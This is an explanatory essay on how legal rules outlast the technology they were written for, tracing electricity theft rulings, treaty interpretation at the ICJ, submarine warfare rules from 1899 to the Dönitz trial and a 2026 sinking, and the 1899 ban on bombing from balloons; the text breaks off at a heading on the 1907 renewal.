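# How Legal Rules Written Before a Technology Are Stretched, Ignored or Reinterpreted

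## What can happen when a rule meets a technology its authors did not foresee?

Legislators and diplomats write rules for the technology of their own time, and the rules usually stay in force after the technology changes. Someone then has to decide whether an old rule covers the new thing and, if so, what it requires. This question can arise when a theft law from the gaslight era is applied to electric current, when rules about how warships may stop merchant ships are applied to submarines, or when rules about attacks by soldiers are applied to weapons that choose their targets by software. New statutes take time and new treaties usually take longer, so judges, officials and military commanders often have to decide using the existing text.

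Broadly, five things can happen. A court or government may stretch the rule, applying its words to the new technology while treating their meaning as unchanged. It may reinterpret the rule, leaving the text as it is but openly accepting that the words now mean something different. People may ignore the rule, acting as if it did not bind them and offering no reading of it that would justify what they do. The rule may lapse, either formally, because it had an expiry date, or in practice, because people have long disregarded it without being punished. Or lawmakers may write a new rule that replaces the old one or stands beside it to fill the gap.

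These outcomes can overlap. A rule that is ignored for long enough can lapse, and a court that reinterprets a rule may well insist that it is only applying it. Scholars have several theories of why one outcome follows rather than another, but the outcomes are easiest to see in a small case.

### Electricity and the law of theft

Under the German criminal code of 1871, theft meant taking a movable "thing" (*Sache*) that belonged to someone else. Lawyers of the period understood a thing as a physical substance that takes up space, whether solid, liquid or gas, so burning someone else's lighting gas was theft. Steam power and water power counted as forces, not things. At least some writers thought physicists, rather than lawyers, should say whether electricity was more like gas or steam power.

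Meanwhile people were tapping electric current without paying for it. In two decisions of the late 1890s the Reichsgericht, the highest court of the German Empire, held that this was not theft because current is not a thing. Parliament reacted quickly. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität*, an entry in an index to the parliamentary debates, records a first reading on 27 February 1900, a committee of 14 members, a third and final reading on 23 March, and a law on 9 April. The law left the theft provision unchanged and added a new offence.

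The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on much the same conduct on 23 May 1921 and reached the opposite result. The accused had used electricity for free by switching off the meter at certain times. The Dutch theft article punishes the taking of a "good" (*goed*), and the judges held that electricity is a good because human beings can control it. The Dutch information lawyer Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, describes the ruling as extending the idea of a material object down to the energy of electrons. The Dutch judges stretched their rule, so the Netherlands needed no new statute to convict, while the German judges declined to stretch theirs and left parliament to supply another.

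Vocabulary cannot fully explain the difference, though "good" is perhaps a looser word than "thing". *Neue Justiz* (1971), an East German law journal, reported a ruling that the word *Sachen* ("things") in an East German criminal provision does include electrical energy. Courts and legislatures elsewhere split in a similar way. In *United States v. Ignacio Carlos* (1911), the Philippine Supreme Court held that a customer who led current around the meter with a "jumper" was guilty of larceny, the common-law name for theft. *Abstracting of electricity*, a section of a 1916 statute in the Irish Statute Book, instead created a separate felony with the same punishment as simple larceny.

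The disagreement was about whether something can be stolen because of what it consists of or because of how people control, use and pay for it. The first approach draws lawyers into arguments about physics. Hövermann's book *Recht und Elektrizität* (2018) traces how German lawyers brought scientific knowledge about electricity into legal argument between 1887 and 1938. Some later commentators still argue this way, saying that electrons are matter as well as waves, so current was always a thing that could be stolen and the statute of 1900 was unnecessary. Brodowski (2010) rejects this in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons*, an article on whether charging a mobile phone at work is a crime. The objection seems right, because the offender takes the use of energy. The electrons move only tiny distances, and over time these movements largely cancel out.

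### Why criminal courts hesitate to reason by analogy

Criminal courts are more restricted than other courts because the state may punish a person only for conduct that a law had already made criminal when the person acted. This principle is in Article 103(2) of the German constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. German lawyers derive from it a ban on analogy. A judge may interpret a provision by asking whether the case falls within what its words can mean, but may not apply the provision to a case outside that range because it is similar in the respects that matter. *Die Wortsinngrenze bei der Auslegung*, an essay on this limit, objects to the argument that something falls outside the bare wording of a provision but within its sense, which a criminal court may not use as a basis for conviction.

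Two considerations support the ban. People should be able to find out beforehand what will get them punished, and a legislature should decide what is a crime, rather than a court looking back at the event. The electricity thief gets little sympathy on either ground, since anyone who bypasses a meter knows that somebody is losing money. This probably makes the case good for teaching, because judges are supposed to resist a strong temptation to convict. According to Brodowski, no other offence illustrates the ban better, and every German law student learns it. In private law, where disputes are usually about who bears a loss, judges openly extend old rules to similar cases.

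Generous interpretation is harder to distinguish from analogy than the principle suggests. The Dutch judges held that electricity *is* a good, without admitting to any analogy, and so had to work out over the following decades what else was. In the sequence Dommering traces, the court held in 1982 that money in a bank account is a good because of money's function in society. In 1995 it held that a PIN code is not, because it is a combination of digits stored in somebody's mind. In 1996 it held that computer data is not a good either, because a person who loses a good no longer has it, whereas the owner of copied data still does. In 2012 it held that a virtual amulet and a virtual mask in the online game RuneScape were goods. Two attackers had beaten a thirteen-year-old boy and threatened him with knives until he opened his account, then transferred the items to themselves. The court added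 that some objects have features of both goods and data, and that their classification then depends heavily on the circumstances.

Dommering doubts whether the electricity ruling did more good than harm. In Dommering's view, the person in 1921 had really interfered with the measurement of consumption, and the court's decision to treat energy as an object has made it impossible to predict when the theft article applies. Dommering also argues that the RuneScape attackers could easily have been convicted of extortion and threats. The criticism has force, but it leaves open how many unpunished cases a country should tolerate while it waits for parliament to act.

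### How international rules change

International law has no parliament that can pass a statute quickly. States make most of its written rules by treaty, and a treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law is unwritten and arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Consistent practice without that belief does not create a rule. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Menace ou emploi d'armes nucléaires* (1996), an advisory opinion, which unlike a judgment between two states does not bind anyone. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some governments argued that fifty years of restraint had become a customary ban. Others replied that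 the circumstances that might justify use had fortunately not arisen. Because states were deeply divided about why they had held back, the judges found no *opinio juris* and hence no customary ban. A long series of General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not change this, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions.

A customary rule can also weaken when some states stop following it and others stop objecting. At first the new conduct looks just like a breach, and people can tell only later, if at all, that the rule has changed.

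Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider how the parties have since applied it. Drafting records serve mainly as a backup. With old treaties, it is harder to decide whether to use the ordinary meaning the words had for the drafters or the one they have for readers today.

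The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). An 1858 treaty set part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua along the San Juan River. It gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the water and Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation *con objetos de comercio*. A century and a half later, Costa Rican boats were carrying tourists. Nicaragua argued that the phrase meant "with articles of trade", and that even if it meant "for the purposes of commerce", commerce in 1858 meant buying and selling goods. Costa Rica relied on nineteenth-century dictionaries in which *comercio* could mean any dealings between people, a meaning that would also have covered visits by health workers and teachers.

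The judges accepted neither reading. Translating the phrase as "with articles of trade" would have made the rest of the sentence meaningless, and both governments had translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" in 1887. The Costa Rican reading was too broad, because it would have covered practically every boat on the river and left the words without effect.

The International Court of Justice then had to decide whether the original or the present meaning of "commerce" applied. It started from what the parties had jointly intended when they made the treaty, which often means keeping the original sense. It had done this in 1952 with the word "dispute" in a treaty of 1836, and in 1999 with "centre of the main channel" in an agreement of 1890. But it said a later meaning can apply in two cases. The parties' conduct after the treaty may amount to a tacit agreement to depart from their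 first intention. Or they may have intended from the start to use a word whose meaning could change, which the court presumes as a general rule if the term is generic and the treaty is to last for a very long time or without limit. "Commerce" names a whole class of activity and the right was perpetual, so the present meaning applied. Costa Rican boats could therefore carry tourists as long as somebody paid the operator more than a token price. The right did not cover police boats or free public services.

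The judges presumed this intention without pointing to anything the negotiators of 1858 had written or said about future meanings of the word. They described their reading as loyalty to the original bargain, but since they were willing to apply today's meaning even if it differed from the old one, it fits the definition of reinterpretation better than that of stretching. *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (Opinio Juris, 2009) drew attention to a critique by the lawyer Marko Milanovic, who thought the court's method confused. Others saw the ruling as a notable step. According to the *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a scholarly comment, lawyers had associated evolving interpretation particularly with human rights treaties, and it had been less evident in general international law.

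The presumption helps interpret broad words in lasting treaties, but it is much less useful when a treaty names one particular machine or runs for only a few years.

### Old humanitarian law and new weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up whenever a new weapon appears. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack are the steps that commanders must take, so far as feasible, to check their targets and spare civilians. (The law of self-defence has a proportionality rule of its own, which concerns how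 much force a state may use in answer to an armed attack.)

The delegates who codified this law at The Hague in 1899 knew that their list of rules was incomplete, so they included a passage now known as the Martens clause, after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens. Under its modern version, in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles that derive from custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience". In practice, a commander may not conclude that a weapon is free of all legal limits merely because no treaty mentions it.

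Nuclear weapons were invented after most of the principles of humanitarian law were established, and the diplomatic conferences of 1949 and 1974–1977 left them aside. In 1996 the International Court of Justice nevertheless held that the law covers them. The judges reasoned that its principles are humanitarian in character and therefore govern every weapon, including those not yet invented. They cited the Martens clause as further confirmation. Perhaps more tellingly, no government that appeared had argued otherwise. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all nuclear powers, expressly accepted that the law of war governed the use of their nuclear weapons.

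States disagreed, however, about whether nuclear weapons could ever be used lawfully. The United Kingdom argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians and so could be lawful. Opponents answered that blast, heat and radiation can never be confined to a military target. The judges endorsed neither position. They considered the use of such weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but could not conclude with certainty that it would be unlawful in every circumstance. By seven votes to seven, decided by the President's casting vote, they held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of war, but that they could not say whether it would do so in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

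### Naming the device or naming the effect

The nuclear opinion shows the weakness of technology-neutral rules, which regulate an effect or a kind of conduct without naming a particular device. New inventions do not make such a rule outdated, but states can all accept that it applies and still disagree completely about what it forbids. Partly for this reason, governments have kept adding specific prohibitions, such as those on expanding bullets, poison gas and certain mines, to the general principles.

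A rule that names a specific device is clearer but easier to get around. The best-known example in the law of war is the 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. Germany's 1900 electricity statute, the *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit*, had the same defect on a smaller scale. It punished only drawing power through a conductor "not intended" for regular withdrawal, which covered running a wire around the meter and little else. By 1908 the Reichstag had adopted a resolution asking the governments for an amendment to protect electrical energy more effectively, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität* entry for that year's justice budget.

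The conductor requirement is still in section 248c of the present criminal code, and it produces odd results. A 2009 case in a German labour court concerned an employee dismissed for charging a mobile phone at work, at a reported cost of 0.00014 euros. The employer withdrew the dismissal, but the criminal question remained. Brodowski explains that using the employer's own cooker without permission is not an offence, because its cable is there to draw current. On a widespread view, plugging in one's own appliance against instructions may be an offence, because its cable is not meant to draw current there. Whether someone commits a crime by using an appliance found on the premises can therefore depend on whether it was already plugged in.

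## Why did the rules for capturing merchant ships fail to restrain submarines?

When navies began buying submarines in numbers around 1900, no law had been written for them. The prize rules, a mostly unwritten body of law, governed how a warship could stop, search and capture a merchant ship. They named no type of warship, so on their face they covered submarines as well as cruisers. But they depended on the warship having enough sailors to crew a captured ship as well, room for its passengers, and enough strength to lie on the surface beside it. In 1930 and 1936 governments confirmed that submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. But by the end of 1941 Germany, Britain and the United States were all sinking merchant ships without warning.

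### How a warship captured a merchant ship

A state at war could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it could normally only capture a merchant ship, which counted as a civilian object with a civilian crew even under the enemy's flag. This protection was always under strain. The American naval lawyer Robertson points out in *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* that few countries can fight a war without supplies from overseas, so their enemies have a strong reason to go after the ships that carry them.

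A capture began when the warship signalled the merchant ship to stop. If the merchant ship sailed on, the warship fired a blank charge and then a shot across the bow. Officers went aboard to examine the ship's papers (the "visit") and could then inspect the cargo (the "search"). They could capture an enemy ship whatever it was carrying, apart from a few exempt kinds such as hospital ships and small coastal vessels. They could capture a neutral ship only for particular reasons, such as breaking a blockade or carrying contraband, meaning goods useful to the enemy's war effort. The captors then put a prize crew of their own sailors aboard to take the ship to port, where a prize court decided whether they could keep it.

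A captain who could not bring a captured ship into port, perhaps for lack of sailors or because the enemy might recapture it, could sink it, but first had to move the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers to safety. Neutral ships had stronger protection. Under the London Declaration of 1909, which tried to codify the rules but which no state ratified, a captain could sink a captured neutral ship only if taking it to port would endanger the warship or its operation. A merchant ship lost its protection if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Even then, the warship was supposed to increase force gradually and sink the ship only as a last resort.

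### What made compliance dangerous for a submarine

A submarine relies on concealment to survive, and it lost that protection as soon as it surfaced to order a merchant ship to stop. A single shell hole in the hull could then leave it unable to dive. Otto Kranzbühler, who defended the German submarine commander Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg after the Second World War, told the court that one artillery hit was nearly always fatal to a submarine but usually did a merchant ship little harm. The Canadian military lawyer Fenrick, in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*, quotes Kranzbühler at length and considers parts of his analysis better than the court's.

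A submarine with a crew of a few dozen could rarely spare a prize crew to sail a captured ship to port, so it nearly always had to sink the ship. It had no room for the ship's crew and passengers, so it usually ordered them into the lifeboats. That might be tolerable in calm weather near a coast but could easily kill them in the North Atlantic in winter.

Submarines could follow the prize rules in favourable conditions, but doing so grew steadily more dangerous while the rules stayed almost the same. In October 1914 the German submarine U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, put sailors aboard and examined the papers before sinking it. Britain later put guns on merchant ships and sent out warships disguised as merchant ships, so a submarine captain who surfaced to give a warning risked an ambush. By the Second World War a merchant ship could report a submarine's position by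 radio at once, and according to Kranzbühler enemy aircraft often attacked within minutes.

### From the 1899 proposal to unrestricted warfare

Governments had discussed submarines before anyone used them against trade. Russia's programme for the Hague peace conference of 1899 included a ban on submarine torpedo boats, but the delegates did not agree to it, and several governments, including France, wanted to remain free to use them. According to Robertson, the discussion dealt more with the unchivalrous way a submarine destroys a ship than with which ships it might destroy. That is understandable, since submarines then had a short range and navies mainly thought of using them against warships near the coast. A second conference in 1907 produced four conventions that touched on merchant ships, but none changed the prize rules.

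Britain and Germany both began to undermine the rules within months of the outbreak of the First World War. On 2 November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, calling this a reprisal for German violations. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. On 4 February 1915 Germany replied by declaring the waters around Britain a war zone, where its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships without following the prize procedure.

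On 7 May 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* without warning off the coast of Ireland. The ship was carrying munitions as well as passengers, and 1,198 people died, 128 of them Americans. The United States, still neutral, protested, and Germany restricted its submarines for a time. In March 1916 a German submarine torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex* in the English Channel, and President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. On 4 May Germany promised, in what became known as the Sussex pledge, that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning or without saving lives, unless the ships tried to escape or resisted.

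This amounted to a promise to follow the prize rules, and Germany broadly kept it for about nine months. Its leaders probably cared less about the law than about keeping the United States out of the war. Once they believed they could cut off Britain's supplies before American troops arrived in strength, they dropped the pledge and resumed unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917. Allied and neutral shipping losses rose from about 370,000 gross tons (a measure of ships' internal volume) in January to about 540,000 in February and well over 800,000 in April. The United States declared war on 6 April. Losses fell once the Allies grouped merchant ships in escorted convoys, which also made it practically impossible for a submarine to stop and search them.

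### The texts of 1922, 1930 and 1936

Britain depended on imports and had the largest surface fleet, so it had the most to gain from abolishing submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* records that Britain failed to persuade the Washington naval conference of 1921–1922 to do so. The five powers (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) signed a compromise treaty instead. It restated the prize rules and banned the use of submarines against merchant shipping, on the ground that the war had shown the "practical impossibility" of such use without breaking the law. Anyone who broke the rules would face trial and punishment as if for piracy. France did not ratify the treaty, and it never came into force.

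When the same powers met again in London in 1930, they dropped the ban, along with the admission that submarines could not raid commerce lawfully, but kept the duty. Article 22 of the London naval treaty held submarines to the same law as surface warships when they acted against merchant ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted, no warship could sink it "without having first placed passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety". Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather, the sea and the nearness of land or of another ship made them safe.

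The negotiators also left out the punishment for individuals. In a trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, defence counsel at Nuremberg cited this omission as a sign that the five powers had not wanted to treat submarine officers as criminals over an unsettled question. Some naval writers also thought the new text was too weak. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1932 argued that a warship had always been able to use force to stop a merchant ship, but that international law had never permitted sinking it before the people aboard were safe. On that view, the exception for ships that refused to stop had loosened the rule.

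The rest of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936. Because Article 22 had no time limit, its signatories restated it that November in a separate document, the *Procès-verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* (1936), which lawyers usually call the London Protocol, and invited other states to join. By Robertson's count, 37 states had joined the 11 signatories before war broke out in 1939. Together they included every country that fought in the Second World War except Romania, so the rule did not fail for lack of members.

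Governments also took the rule seriously at first. During the Spanish Civil War, submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning. In 1937 the leading European powers other than Germany and Italy agreed at Nyon to counter-attack such submarines and, if possible, destroy them. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the attacks.

Fenrick sees a deeper weakness in the London Protocol's unequal burdens, arguing that the laws of war work only when they benefit both sides about equally. Fenrick also sees some basis for viewing the Protocol as a fallback for the surface naval powers, above all Britain, after they failed to outlaw submarine attacks on trade. A navy that controlled the surface could stop enemy trade with cruisers and obey the prize rules with little difficulty. A weaker navy could stop trade only with submarines, which lost most of their value if they obeyed the rules.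 This unequal burden probably explains Germany's conduct better than that of the United States, which had a strong surface fleet and abandoned the rule on its first day in the war.

### How three navies abandoned the rule

When Germany went to war in September 1939, its prize ordinance contained the London rules, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. Britain was meanwhile arming its merchant ships, sending many in convoy and telling them to report any submarine they saw. On 1 October the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, announced that it had also ordered them to ram German submarines if possible. On 17 October the German naval command ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

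Kranzbühler defended that order by comparing two cases. If an unarmed merchant ship sailed under the protection of a slow trawler with two guns, everyone agreed that a submarine could sink it without warning, because sailing in an enemy convoy counted as active resistance. If the merchant ship carried the two guns itself and sailed alone, it was at least as dangerous, yet the prosecution wanted the submarine to surface, order it to stop and wait for it to open fire. The argument is strong for armed ships but weaker for the order of 17 October, which covered all enemy merchant ships while Britain was still arming them. It does not justify attacks on neutral ships.

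Kranzbühler defended attacks on neutral ships by pointing to the war zones. Both sides had declared such zones in the First World War, and the conferences of 1922 and 1930 had not objected to them. A belligerent could lay mines in a declared area and destroy any ship that ignored the warning, and he saw no reason why submarines should not do the same. More generally, he argued that modern methods of war tend to enter the law as reprisals and then, after years of use, no longer need that justification.

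Britain also went beyond what the rule allowed. On 8 May 1940 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that British submarines off Jutland had been under orders since early April to attack all German vessels without warning by day, and vessels of any nationality at night.

The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American submarines had carried a small volume of instructions that required them to obey the London Protocol, but Theodore Roscoe wrote in his semi-official naval history of 1949 that "the polite little law book went overboard". Roscoe says the official ground was reprisal but the real reason was military necessity, because Japan's war effort depended on its shipping. Fenrick cites a study by the historian Talbott, who concluded that the US Navy had decided on unrestricted warfare some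 time before Pearl Harbor. The Navy had already built a long-range submarine and adopted a strategy of economic warfare, and the order of December 1941 followed from those choices. If Talbott is right, reprisal was mostly a pretext.

The campaign still had limits. The Soviet Union stayed neutral towards Japan until 1945, and most of its merchant ships crossed the American war zone in the Pacific unharmed.

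### What the Nuremberg judges decided about Dönitz

Dönitz led the German submarine arm at the start of the war and the whole navy from 1943. The Allies tried him before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg on charges that included waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the London Protocol. The verdict on this charge had several parts, which later writers have often merged.

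The judges found Dönitz not guilty over the attacks on British armed merchant ships. They reasoned, as Robertson quotes them, that the Admiralty had armed these ships, escorted many of them in convoy, ordered them to report submarine sightings and told them to ram submarines, which made the ships part of Britain's naval intelligence network.

The Nuremberg judges found Dönitz guilty of breaching the 1936 London Protocol. He had ordered the sinking of neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared, and the judges did not accept that a state could suspend the Protocol by declaring a zone. He had also told submarine crews not to rescue survivors. In 1942 Allied aircraft had attacked a German submarine while it was helping survivors of the liner *Laconia*. Dönitz then forbade crews to pick up swimmers, right capsized lifeboats or hand out food and water. The defence argued that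 a captain must put the safety of the submarine first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges were prepared to believe this, but held that a captain who could not rescue the people on a merchant ship had to let the ship go. They did not find it proved that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors.

The judges then declined to base any of the punishment on these breaches, citing all the facts proved and two in particular. One was the British order announced on 8 May 1940, which the judgment describes as an order to sink all vessels "at sight" in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. (Robertson suspects a slip for "at night", which would fit Churchill's statement.) The other was a set of written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the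 Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz's ten-year sentence rested on the tribunal's other findings, including that he had waged aggressive war.

Fenrick calls this the only known success in a war crimes trial of the *tu quoque* ("you too") plea, in which the accused points out that the accusers did the same. But in a passage quoted in Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, Kranzbühler explains that he meant Nimitz's answers to show that the German campaign was legal, because the American and German navies had read the treaty in the same way. The judges accepted part of this argument for armed enemy ships. On neutral ships and rescue, they treated Allied conduct only as a reason not to punish Dönitz for the violations.

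### Did the rule die, or did it come to protect fewer ships?

Some lawyers concluded that the London Protocol had lapsed. Alex Kerr, an American naval officer, wrote in 1955 that it was "obsolete" and "defunct". The international lawyer D. P. O'Connell argued that its duties make sense only where a submarine can surface at minimal risk, which it hardly ever can. He inferred from the Dönitz trial that no legal text governs submarine operations in wartime and that naval documents affirm the Protocol only as a formality. Wartime practice supports this view, since the main submarine powers all broke the rule and no court punished anyone for the breach itself.

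Robertson answered Kerr in a 1956 lecture. He argued that judges who reduce a sentence because of extenuating circumstances have still found the accused guilty, and that the Nuremberg judges had said plainly that Dönitz broke the law. He also examined governments' excuses. A state that calls its conduct a reprisal admits that the conduct would otherwise be illegal, and a state that says the enemy's ships had become part of its navy accepts that ordinary merchant ships remain protected. The Protocol is still formally in force, and the Red Cross's treaty entry lists 53 parties, although only Tonga and Fiji formally joined between Iran's accession in January 1939 and the time of Robertson's paper.

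Fenrick accepts that the rule survived but thinks the meaning of "merchant vessel", which the Protocol does not define, became much narrower. In a general war, governments control shipping so closely that most cargo ships become de facto naval auxiliaries, which warships may sink on sight. In a smaller conflict, such as Korea or the Falklands, many merchant ships continue trade unrelated to the fighting, and the Protocol fully protects them.

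This seems the best account of what happened to the duty to warn enemy merchant ships. It fits the verdict on armed merchant ships, the wartime excuses and the safe passage of Soviet ships through the Pacific. But it has two difficulties. First, the judges acquitted Dönitz only over armed British ships, and Fenrick goes beyond the judgment's wording when he reads the acquittal in context as covering all enemy merchant ships. Second, the navies mostly ignored the rule before their lawyers supplied a new meaning of "merchant vessel", whereas one would expect a reinterpretation to come first. The duty to put people in a place of safety fared worse, because nobody offered a reading of it under which submarine crews had complied.

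The Protocol covers a warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", but does not mention aircraft. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, Iraqi aircraft fired missiles at tankers of any nationality carrying Iranian oil. The pilots flew long distances and could not linger, so they could not stop a ship or look after its crew. Robertson doubts whether the Protocol applied to the aircraft.

### What later naval manuals made of it

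Since 1945 lawyers have developed the rule mainly in manuals rather than treaties. During negotiations on the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in the 1970s, the naval powers insisted that most of its rules on attacks should protect civilians on land and leave the law of war at sea unchanged. The British delegate spoke of a "substantial contradiction" between the existing rules at sea, including those of 1936, and the proposed new protections.

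A group of legal and naval experts then tried to bring the two together in the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), which does not bind states but has influenced many national manuals. They adopted the 1977 definition of a military objective, an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. They also listed conduct that may turn an enemy merchant ship into such an objective, including acts of war, helping the enemy's intelligence system, sailing in an enemy convoy and refusing to stop. The US Defense Department's manual is more explicit. It adopts the narrower meaning that Fenrick described, under which a merchant ship that has become a military objective is no longer a "merchant vessel" for the purposes of the 1936 rule.

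National manuals still differ on when a warship may attack a fleeing merchant ship. The American manual allows an attack on an enemy merchant ship that persistently refuses to stop, with or without warning. New Zealand's manual does not count merely changing course to escape as clear resistance. Stephens and Zeith, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argue that the San Remo experts may have widened the right to attack merchant ships while trying to protect them, because the older law was in some respects stricter. They want to restore the older rules on using force in visit and search and in blockades, which allowed a warship to use force to make a ship submit and to sink it only when everything else had failed.

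*The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, whose second edition appeared in 2025, is meant to restate existing law, but an article on it in Just Security acknowledges that maritime powers disagree about attacks on an enemy's "war sustaining" effort. If paying for a war counts as sustaining it, a merchant tanker carrying exported oil may be a lawful target, and a large part of a country's trade loses its protection. Work on an updated San Remo Manual began in 2019 and stalled during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*.

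The old procedure no longer suits surface warships very well either, and any new text will have to deal with that. The largest container ships carry more than 24,000 standard containers, and the captain may not know what is in them. A boarding party can hardly search such a ship at sea.

### Rescue after the sinking of the *Dena*

The duty towards survivors came up again on 4 March 2026, when an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate *Dena* about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. The ship reportedly sank within two or three minutes. Rescuers saved 32 people and recovered more than 80 bodies. Kraska (2026) argues in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law* that the 1936 rules still govern how submarines treat merchant ships but never protected warships. Iran objected that the frigate was unarmed and returning from a ceremonial visit, but a warship is a lawful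 target whatever it is doing, unless it has surrendered or has special protection.

The harder question was whether the submarine had done enough for the sailors in the water. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A captain may therefore sink a warship and then do whatever is possible for the survivors, whereas the London Protocol forbids sinking a merchant ship unless the captain can first make the people on board safe. The argument that a rescue would endanger the submarine, which failed to clear Dönitz, therefore carries weight when the ship is a warship.

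According to the Red Cross commentary on the convention, which Kraska quotes, a submarine may not have to surface for a rescue. Its captain may still have to give the position and the likely presence of survivors once the submarine has moved away and can report without revealing itself. Under the US Navy's handbook, a submarine that cannot safely help must pass the location to a ship, aircraft or shore station at the first opportunity. Newsday (2026) reported that the Pentagon's law of war manual gives the cramped quarters of a submarine as a reason for alerting others instead.

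Accounts differ on whether the Americans did this. Kraska writes that US forces quickly gave the Sri Lankan authorities the location. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) notes that most public reports do not mention a call from the submarine. It finds no breach even if the submarine made no call, because the *Dena* had sent its own distress call and rescuers were on the scene within the hour. Legal experts interviewed for the Associated Press's *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026) also saw no apparent violation in the attack itself, but thought it too early to say whether the submarine had done enough for the survivors. The Just Security argument is persuasive, though it depends on the Americans having known that help was coming, which the article considers almost certain but cannot show. If the frigate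 had sunk too quickly to send a distress call, a report from the submarine might have been the survivors' only chance of rescue.

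## What became of the 1899 ban on bombing from the air?

The first international ban on bombing from the air lasted five years. Governments agreed to it at the Hague peace conference of 1899 and let it expire in 1905. In 1907 they adopted a second version, which is formally still in force but has probably never prevented an air raid. The rules that limit bombing today grew mainly out of an article about undefended towns, a 1923 draft that no state adopted, and the First Additional Protocol of 1977, which came after air forces on both sides of the Second World War had burned down whole cities.

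### Why the first ban had a time limit

In 1899 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, and bombing from balloons had a poor record. According to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026), when Austria sent explosive paper balloons over Venice in 1849, the wind blew some back over the Austrian troops, where they exploded. Russia nevertheless included a ban on bombing from the air in its programme for the conference, alongside its proposal on submarines.

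The American military lawyer Parks (1990) recounts in *Air War and the Law of War* that a subcommittee first adopted a permanent ban with little discussion. Nine days later William Crozier, an American delegate and artillery captain, tried to reopen the matter. He thought a ban suited the balloons of the day, which nobody could steer and whose bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a better machine might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle, end it sooner and spare everyone who was not there. Delegates who banned such a machine permanently would, he said, be "acting entirely in the dark". He proposed a five-year ban instead, and the conference agreed. The French, German, British and American delegates all had instructions to oppose the ban, so a permanent one would probably have failed.

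*Declaration (IV,1)*, whose text the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes, banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", words broad enough to include aeroplanes. But one clause limited the ban to wars between states that had joined the Declaration, and ended it as soon as a state that had not joined entered the war on either side. Without this clause, a non-party could have bombed a party that was not allowed to bomb back. However, the clause released every belligerent at once, and a general war, when civilians would most need the ban, was almost certain to include at least one non-party.

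The ban was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain never signed. Parks counts the United States among the states that ratified, but the Dutch database lists it only as a signatory. Russia and Japan had both ratified, so the ban applied between them from the start of their war in 1904 until the day before they made peace, though neither had an aircraft fit for bombing.

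### The renewal of 1907

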